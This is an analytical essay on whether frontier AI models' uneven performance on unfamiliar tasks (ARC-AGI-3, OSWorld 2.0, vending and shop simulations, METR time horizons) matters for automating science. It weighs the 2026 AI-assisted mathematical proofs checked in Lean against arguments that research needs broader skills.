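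These results do not share a scale. An agent that completes 44% of OSWorld 2.0 is not necessarily closer to human performance than one that earns a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong strategy could make. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects all measurement of AI, because AI tests, unlike thermometers, don't have units of constant size. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better.

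The list is also selective. Researchers wrote about these tasks because models failed at them, so the table can help explain why models fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail at unfamiliar tasks.

### Poor records and uncorrected mistakes

Memory matters in every case except the grid puzzles, which present the whole problem at once. Better memory features alone raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

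Developers are working on this. In OpenAI's Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text, including details it left out of the notes. Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding particular passages in very long texts, scoring 96.3% against 73.8% on the longest version of one test. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol at reasoning over long documents.

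The models also failed to correct early mistakes despite plenty of evidence against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its vending business had failed, Opus 4.7 concluded that a click had teleported its character, and Opus 4.5 relied on wrong notes about the switches in a Pokémon mansion. These tasks have little in common, so a general weakness is a plausible cause.

The remedy may be ordinary, though. One harness nearly solved the public ARC-AGI-3 games by letting the model act on a theory only if it fit every earlier move. Developers can probably also train models to check their beliefs, as they train other habits.

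### Which explanation fits each case

Faulty tests or harnesses partly explain several low scores, but they don't account for most of the shortfall in any of them. Only about 10% of the original OSWorld tasks were invalid, GPT-5.6 Sol still did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 with a better harness, and Pokémon results improved even as developers removed help.

Missing skills best explain the failures on ARC-AGI-2, where scores passed 90% within 16 months and the laboratories had probably trained on similar puzzles. The main evidence against this is that Beger and colleagues found that models from before GPT-6 sometimes failed to follow a rule they had just stated correctly.

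Results on the original OSWorld fit the same explanation, since a model trained specifically to operate computers beat a general-purpose model released a month earlier. However, scripts may account for some of the progress.

Progress in Pokémon depended mostly on vision. Opus 4.7 finished the game once it could see the boulder switches. However, Fable 5, which finished FireRed, could not cross the first route in Crystal and progressed about a third as fast in a fan-made game with few guides. A generality gap would produce this decline in less familiar games, although the fan-made game also has a harder starting area.

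OSWorld 2.0 seems to require habits the models lacked, such as checking finished work and keeping track of new instructions. OpenAI says Astra improved at some of these, but its partial score on the offline tasks was only 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for Sol. Either these habits matter less than OSWorld 2.0 suggests, or Astra still lacks some of them.

The Vending-Bench 2 results also suggest a weakness in a specific skill, probably purchasing. Fable 5 earned about half as much as Opus 4.7 but beat it on most other tests, so a general weakness would not explain the gap. Andon Market is harder to explain this way. Its agent had to decide what people in one neighbourhood would want to buy, and it is difficult to name a narrow skill that would have been enough for that.

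A generality gap best fits the first results on ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers. Models failed in similar ways across ARC-AGI-3 games with very different rules, and they did not improve at Earthborne Rangers even though they could read the rules and look up the cards. Working out a new environment and learning from practice are both close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

But both failures shrank within six months, the first on hidden games and the second without the overpowered card. If a general gap caused them, either that gap has narrowed greatly or the tests measured only part of it.

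Novelty alone doesn't seem to predict which problems remain. ARC-AGI-3 was the least familiar test in the table, and the leading models have saturated it. Problems remain in OSWorld 2.0 and the shops, which involve familiar programs and business ideas. These tasks take much longer, and a mistake may have no visible effect until much later. The comparison isn't conclusive, because developers can generate large numbers of practice games but can't generate real customers.

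### Did GPT-6 Astra improve in general?

If the failures had a common cause, a model that overcame one should also have improved at the others. OpenAI's two models from the summer of 2026 allow a rough check. The table combines OpenAI's launch results with results from ARC Prize and Andon Labs.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Plays games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
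| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploits recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Works out how a program functions without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| AutomationBench | Carries out business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a vending machine for a year | $9,619 | $15,515 |
| DeepSWE | Solves software problems | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| MedChemBench | Solves problems in medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
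| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Many tests combined | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The gain on ARC-AGI-3 may be limited to that kind of game. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, and a general improvement should have raised the index by more than 0.3.

The other reading is that the index hardly measures the ability the games test. Claude Opus 5 scores 63.1 on the index, two points above Astra, but its official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2% is less than half of Astra's in the standard harness. The two measures don't move together, but they would also diverge if ARC-AGI-3 mainly rewarded practice. An index can also stay flat because gains on some of its tests cancel losses on others, and Artificial Analysis found both gains and losses for Astra.

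The other rows suggest something in between. Astra's large gains are mostly on tasks where a model acts, sees the result and tries again, but they cover games, security, office work and trading, which is much broader than one game format. Memorization is unlikely to explain the ExploitBench result, because the flaws came from the previous three months.

Still, most of these tests involve programming or business software, and OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Astra scored about the same as Sol on DeepSWE, although Sol was already above 70%. The most likely explanation is that Astra improved at interactive work in general, partly because it was trained for it, while its other abilities changed little. Testing Astra on Witness, the private puzzle games where Opus 5 had improved only modestly, would help show whether the gain extends beyond the kinds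 of tasks it practiced.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern over a longer period. Progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly tried to improve. It did not speed up on another measure, the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on the test's setup, in which models work without external tools, but there was also too little earlier data to detect a change reliably.

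Robot control is better evidence of a general improvement. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, including on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots.

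This is only one field, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out related training, but such results should be rare if a large generality gap remains. Mowshowitz found that the model's other gains over Opus 5.5 were uneven, small on some tests and large on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. Opus 5.5 remained ahead on two tests where a judge evaluates the finished work.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

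*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reliably answer short questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants that, for instance, use different names or rearrange the picture.

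Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from those six would all be correct. If one of the six is wrong, only five of the 15 possible draws avoid it, so the chance is one in three. The group's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers the score from 100% to 33%.

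The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on one try and 63.0% on the stricter measure.

Some results count against Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that models rarely fail because they lack the ability. Averaged across 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when any of four tries could count, so it was mostly failing the same few questions each time. The conclusion also sets a low bar for ability, since it relies on the top models solving at least one question in nearly every group.

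It is also unclear whether people would be more consistent. Individual testers, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved. If mistakes were unrelated, a person with that accuracy who never changed an answer would get all four questions in a group right about 68% of the time. The models' 85.8% is therefore not evidence that they are less reliable than people.

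People and models made different mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual errors, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. Models did worst on visual questions, where people did best. People did worst on questions involving mathematics, symbols or verbal reasoning.

Extra reasoning helped models much less with pictures. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If a model has misread the picture, more reasoning won't get it to the right answer. Misreading was also the problem with the boulder switches in Pokémon.

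This looks like a missing skill, though not one as simple as counting. Models that failed one version of a question usually answered the other three correctly, and models from different companies tended to fail the same version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial question. The difficulty seems to come from particular images or wordings, which would make it harder to fix through training than a general weakness at counting.

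In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, as when a well-known riddle had a key condition changed. Models made the same kind of mistake when they mistook new ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris or Breakout. This mistake was much less common than visual errors on these questions, but the questions were also far more familiar than the games.

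Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the leading models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions.

### Fast progress on long software tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes.

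*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large could put the latest horizon as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

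Making tasks longer by the same factor does not always make them harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found little difference in difficulty between tasks that take a person two minutes and those that take 30. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

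Even newer models fail more than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, although a typical task takes a person only 1.6 hours. METR's results suggest that length alone does not explain these failures. Agents can keep track of long software tasks more easily because the work is text, which they can search and often run to see whether it works.

A long horizon on METR's tasks also overstates what a model can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from a separate index of AI capability, so the ratios are rough, but the error that ErnestScribbler describes is far too small to explain them.

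### Taste and judgment

The best models' remaining weaknesses are often hard to score. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

In the business test, Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and it estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of business students, but the systems needed to run the service did not exist yet.

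The literature course showed a subtler weakness. The poet W. H. Auden originally taught the course, and the model read all of his published scholarship for the project. But when Mollick asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, it gave confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 made a similar mistake when they had the right information but did not use it.

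These tests come from one user, Mollick, who was sometimes unsure whether a fault came from the model, unclear instructions or a difference in taste. METR found a related weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

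But the designs are improving. METR now rates the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

Most of the tests in the six cases would not detect poor judgment of this kind, because they give the model a goal and score the result by fixed rules. Andon Market comes closest to testing for it, because its agent also had to choose what kind of shop to run.

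## The argument that automated science can bypass the gap

Much of research also has a clear goal and fixed rules for judging the result. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a new algorithm either runs faster than the old one or doesn't. People who hold the bypass view think AI systems can therefore automate science while they are still bad at some things that people find easy. Their argument runs as follows:

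1. Developers can split much of research into parts that they can specify clearly enough to hand to an AI system.
2. A proof checker, a test program or an experiment can show whether many of the results are right.
3. A system that can check its results can make many attempts and keep the ones that work.
4. A system can therefore do most of the work of science without every everyday skill, such as working out a new game or running a shop.

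The conclusion depends on how much of science is work that developers can specify and check. If nearly all of it is, the generality gap hardly matters.

### Research as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out an early version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developers build AI systems to perform particular tasks, such as translation, which Drexler calls services, and he rejected the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that can do everything. Developing a new service is also a set of tasks, including interpreting what users want, suggesting a design, testing it and improving it once people use it. In his slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler called research and development "A bunch of tasks to automate".

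On this view, the systems that handle development build a new system whenever a new kind of task comes up, so no single system has to handle every unfamiliar task. The process as a whole is general even if each system it produces is narrow.

Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. A person learns a job by doing it, but a developer can pool the experience of many copies of an AI system, train a better version and distribute it. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers could learn from millions of miles of driving a day. A model that doesn't improve over ten games of Earthborne Rangers could still be useful in research if its developer can retrain it between projects. Retraining helps less when there is little experience to pool, as at the start of a new line of research.

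Drexler's formal argument starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so Drexler concludes that AI will automate them too. The hypothesis assumes much of what is in dispute, because if AI can eventually do every human task, the generality gap must close at some point. The argument also doesn't show that research would be automated first.

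The bypass view gets better support from a more modest claim in the same work, that even narrow automation could greatly speed up research by testing people's ideas faster. By 2019, programs could already search for better neural network designs, although people had to define the range of designs to search. Drexler expected defining that range and making fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Faster testing would fall short of automated science, since people would still choose many of the questions.

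### Automating AI research first

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, focus on one field, AI research. They imagine systems that do all of it, from formulating questions and designing experiments to building and testing new AI systems. Forethought, which published their work, acknowledged that AI systems at the time struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

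These systems would need much broader abilities than Drexler's individual services, but only within one field. They could be useless at running a shop and still produce better AI systems, which might then have fewer weaknesses. Automated research could therefore begin before the generality gap closed, and would then close it.

Eth and Davidson argue that this could set off a feedback loop like the one Karnofsky described. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. In a simple model, each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times, and the pace of research rises in proportion to that efficiency. Each doubling of research then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, but if *r* is 0.5, each takes about 41% longer and the loop slows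 down.

Eth and Davidson conclude from data on past algorithms that AI progress could speed up even without more computer chips. They also see possible ways around two potential obstacles, slow training and expensive experiments. However, their conclusion concerns what would happen once AI systems could do all of AI research, so it is not evidence that systems with a generality gap can reach that point.

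### Many attempts and a strict checker

Checking can compensate for a lot of unreliability. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 500 have a 99% chance.

The system must also distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose it makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 are correct, and its checker accepts all the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones. It will keep 99 wrong answers along with the 100 correct ones, so almost half of what it keeps will be wrong. If the checker instead accepts only one wrong answer in a million, nearly all of what it keeps will be correct. An unreliable model can therefore produce more trustworthy results than a better model if its checker is stricter.

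Real attempts are not independent, though. On the office tasks in APEX-Agents, for example, Claude Fable 5 mostly failed the same ones each time. More attempts help only if the system tries different approaches and can succeed with at least one of them.

### FrontierMath against ARC-AGI-3

In the summer of 2026, models' scores on research diverged from their scores in unfamiliar environments, which suggests that the two require different abilities.

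FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of original problems written by mathematicians, with definite answers that a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, which are close to research. Each problem states exactly what to find, and nothing changes while the model thinks. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the model has to work out even the goal. The table combines OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra with the scores from different harnesses.

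| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30.2% | none given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Sol beat Opus 5 at mathematics and lost to it at the games, but this is weak evidence. Most of the FrontierMath percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so the two models were only about four problems apart. Sol may also have played the games with fewer memory features than Opus 5.

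The contrast within Sol's own results is more convincing. It solved more than four-fifths of the mathematics problems, but OpenAI estimates that even with better memory it did worse at the games than the average human tester. Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that in any network that stays connected if any one link breaks, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Sol is the clearest example of a model that did original research despite a measured weakness in unfamiliar environments.

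Astra is a similar example with different weaknesses. OpenAI says it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, though "helped" doesn't specify how much of the proof came from people. The record had stood at 246 for more than a decade until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Astra could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games by then but was still far from a strong result in Vending-Bench 2.

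### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Larger results followed within weeks. Most of the important ones came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found.

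| Result | Model | What people contributed | What the formal proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better bound on the zeros of the zeta function (August) | Unreleased research version of Claude | Set the problem, checked the paper | The new bound |
| 722 manuscripts (October 6) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Supplied the problems, mostly with one prompt | About 45% of the papers |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 20) | Claude | Chose the approach, guided the work | The whole result |
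| VP ≠ VNP (November 23) | Internal research version of Claude; OpenAI published its own proof | Helped with the presentation of Claude's paper | The main result |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (December 4) | Internal OpenAI model | Unclear | That the conjecture is false |

OpenAI's October release is the closest example of many attempts followed by selection. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch, the manuscripts contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, roughly 9% of those the model tried. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes checking all the Lean proofs in the release for internal consistency, but more than half of the papers had no Lean proofs, so someone has to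 check those another way.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis needed much more human help. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. An unreleased Claude model had tried to prove the hypothesis in the summer. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the model coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens. It failed, but Anthropic says it raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

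Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, then worked on the problem with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then got far ahead of him. A known proof of a related result relies on counting how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating that count with a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

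Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this alone. The failed summer attempt fits that view, although it used an earlier model and lasted less than two days. Alpöge's own account also supports Marcus on the choice of approach, a part of research that automated science would have to include.

For this reason, the proof of VP ≠ VNP is better evidence for the bypass view than the more famous Riemann proof. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have more terms. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the determinant is quick to compute, but with the best known method for the permanent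 that uses only addition and multiplication, the work keeps doubling as the table grows. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no fast method of this kind exists for the permanent, and a formal proof in Lean now confirms it.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that a research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says OpenAI's proof shares some ideas with Claude's but differs at key steps. Having two proofs from two companies makes it less likely that the result depended on one lucky run or one gifted collaborator.

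In the most recent result, OpenAI's model constructed an "exotic" four-dimensional sphere, a space that can be matched to the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Under the smooth Poincaré conjecture, no such space exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the six papers also include the claim that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof doesn't cover that claim, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results might contain problems, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

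The model built on human work here too. One of its two routes to the result uses lasagna modules, mathematical tools that Morrison had defined earlier with two colleagues (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). Human mathematicians also build on each other's tools, so this doesn't count against the model, but it does mean the result isn't evidence that AI systems can develop a new field from nothing.

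In the major cases, people had also stated the problem precisely long before a model attempted it. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can solve well-specified problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but much weaker evidence that they can decide which problems are worth specifying.

### What a proof checker leaves out

Even in mathematics, checking takes some care. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks: that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and volunteers finished the main checks within about a day. Few results in other sciences could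 be tested so strictly so quickly.

A correct Lean proof does not guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. The formal result can still be correct, but nobody may have checked the written argument.

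A checker also doesn't show why something is true. Alpöge has not mastered large parts of his own proof, and he didn't publish a written version. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would run to about 60,000 pages, which is far too long for anyone to read, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

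An AI proof that people don't understand is a problem for automated science because researchers use explanations, as well as results, to decide what to try next. The problem may be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October experts had come to understand an earlier AI proof of a related result. An AI system might also use a proof that no person understands, which would keep research moving but leave people less able to direct it.

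### Is mathematics a special case?

One objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A model can test a proof without a laboratory, and wrong proofs almost never pass. In most sciences, a test takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

Some people expect the methods to spread anyway. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI's dangers, argued that the methods should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described many aspects of science as a combination of engineering and mathematics. In early September, he expected that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields" within a year, according to Axios.

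AI research produces numbers that a system can try to improve, such as a model's test score or training cost, but these are much weaker checks than Lean's proof checking. SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct solutions, and practice on similar puzzles probably raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. A system that optimized such scores could easily produce models that improve only on the test.

Protein design is a useful test outside mathematics because a laboratory has to check the designs. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen target molecules, often an early step in developing a drug. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

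That success rate would be poor for a product, but it can be useful in a search. If the designs succeeded or failed independently, a laboratory testing 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. The process fits Drexler's account, because specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. However, binding is fairly simple to measure. It takes years to find out whether a protein makes a safe and effective medicine, so a system can't make thousands of attempts and keep the best.

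Other results suggest progress in biology has been slower. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the FrontierMath score rose by 14.6 percentage points, while the score on GeneBench Pro, a biology test, rose by 4.8 points in OpenAI's results, from 32.3% to 37.1%. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the biology test had far more room for improvement. So the objection seems largely right for now. The bypass argument is strong for mathematics, plausible for parts of engineering and AI research, and much less certain where checks on results are slow or ambiguous.

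### Astra led in both mathematics and games

Another objection is based on the last row of the table comparing FrontierMath with ARC-AGI-3, where the model with the best mathematics score also mastered the games. Perhaps a model had to close the gap before it could produce the largest mathematical results, and Sol had only got as far as a model can without closing it.

All the results from unreleased models except the August bound appeared after Astra had mastered ARC-AGI-3. The unreleased models seem to have no published scores on that test, but public models from both companies had mastered it by November, so the unreleased ones could probably play the games too. If so, their proofs cannot show that AI systems can do research at this level while they are still bad at unfamiliar games.

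But two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. OpenAI and Anthropic were training their models harder on many kinds of task at once, so a new model would tend to be better at both. If skill at the games were necessary for research mathematics, Sol should not have been able to solve a longstanding open problem. Harder open problems may still require this skill, and three models are too few to rule that out.

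The models' other weaknesses are stronger evidence for the bypass view. At the start of December 2026, no published result showed an agent completing even half the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and the leading models still had a lot of room to improve in Vending-Bench 2. The unreleased models may have been better at such work, but they probably still had some of these weaknesses. Whatever causes the weaknesses did not prevent the mathematical results.

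## The argument that automated science must cross the gap

Most of the mathematical results of 2026 began with a question that people had already stated precisely, and a program could check the answer. Few researchers in other fields have both advantages. A biologist may have to decide which question deserves a year's work, run instruments and unfamiliar software, notice that a result looks wrong, and get better at all of this with practice. On the crossing view, these parts of the job will keep AI systems from automating science while the generality gap remains. The view rests on four premises:

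1. Research includes choosing questions, running equipment and software, noticing what is odd and learning on the job.
2. These activities draw on the abilities that the six cases test, such as working out an unfamiliar situation, using a computer for hours and improving with practice.
3. As long as models are weak in these abilities, people have to do that part of the work.
4. The slowest part of the work limits the whole.

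Together they imply that AI systems could take over a large share of research and still leave people setting the pace.

The link between research and the six cases is the easiest premise to doubt. Epoch AI drew this link when it introduced its Earthborne Rangers test, writing that for a new job or a new scientific idea, "the core activity of figuring something out from scratch is similar". The analogy is loose because a scientist can ask colleagues and read earlier work, but has no rulebook and no guarantee that a good answer exists.

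The cases are least relevant to choosing questions, because nearly all of them give the model a goal. Choosing questions may still be the hardest part to automate. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* summarizes a discussion in which Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can state in advance. O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Optimizing the work on games would not have led to next-word prediction.

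### The tasks of a medical scientist

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the first premise in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of AI companies, several of whom expected AI to do the most good by speeding up research.

The essay lists 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, an occupational survey. Erdil and Barnett judge that only six of them need just abstract reasoning, a term they use broadly to include writing reports, programming and proving theorems. Of the five most important tasks, only standardizing drug doses and methods of immunization is among the six. The other four are handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies, and preparing and analysing tissue samples. If all 14 tasks took the same amount of time and AI did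 these six instantly, the scientist would finish the work 1.75 times as fast.

The labels are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, planning a study is labelled as needing more than reasoning, but advising health departments is not. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, this time with a separate category for work that needs complex computer use but no physical presence. That category is probably the most outdated, because agents were much better at computer work by late 2026, but this improvement doesn't enable them to do physical tasks such as preparing a tissue sample.

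Erdil and Barnett concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures before they could reliably file an expense claim. This counts against the cruder argument that AI has to master office work before it can do any original research. It is weaker evidence against Erdil and Barnett, whose essay is about whole occupations and had already put proving theorems among the things reasoning models would do well.

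### Skills that nobody can train in advance

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made the best-known argument about learning on the job. By June 2025, he had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast to do tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which should have suited them well. He thought the fundamental problem was that they didn't get better over time as a human employee would.

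Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written instructions to the next. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. A model that starts each session with only its notes is like the next student. The flat scores at Earthborne Rangers in July 2026 were consistent with this, although three newer models have since improved substantially with practice.

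A second essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), applied the point to laboratory work. A biologist had told Patel and an AI researcher that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just resembled one. The AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed what makes people useful, which is that they can learn such tasks without a training process built for each one. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, and a day's work involves a hundred small judgments of this kind, so he thought building a training process for each would not be worthwhile.

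This is close to a direct answer to Drexler, who expected AI systems to develop a new service for each new kind of task. The disagreement is largely about cost. If an AI system could set up the macrophage training by itself for a few dollars, Patel's objection would be much weaker. In a comment on Patel's June essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thought that a training process run by the AI itself could probably already work for the podcast jobs, but that nobody had turned it into an easy product.

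Greenblatt also said that when models learn from experience, they judge their own success less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt. He considered both to be differences of degree that were shrinking. A model that needs thousands of examples would be at a serious disadvantage in a job where a colleague gives feedback once a month.

According to O'Neill, as 张 reports, a model frequently retrained with small updates for one company or one task starts to lose its general abilities after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, disrupts those abilities less but adds little new knowledge.

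### How one slow part limits the whole

The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. If *p* is the share of working time that AI makes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose 80% of the work on a project becomes 100 times faster and the rest doesn't change. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 20.8 days, with 20 for the unchanged part and 0.8 for the faster part. That is about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project could not go more than five times faster.

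After that, nearly all further gains have to come from the slow part. If researchers did the remaining 20% twice as fast, the whole project would run about 9.3 times as fast as it did originally.

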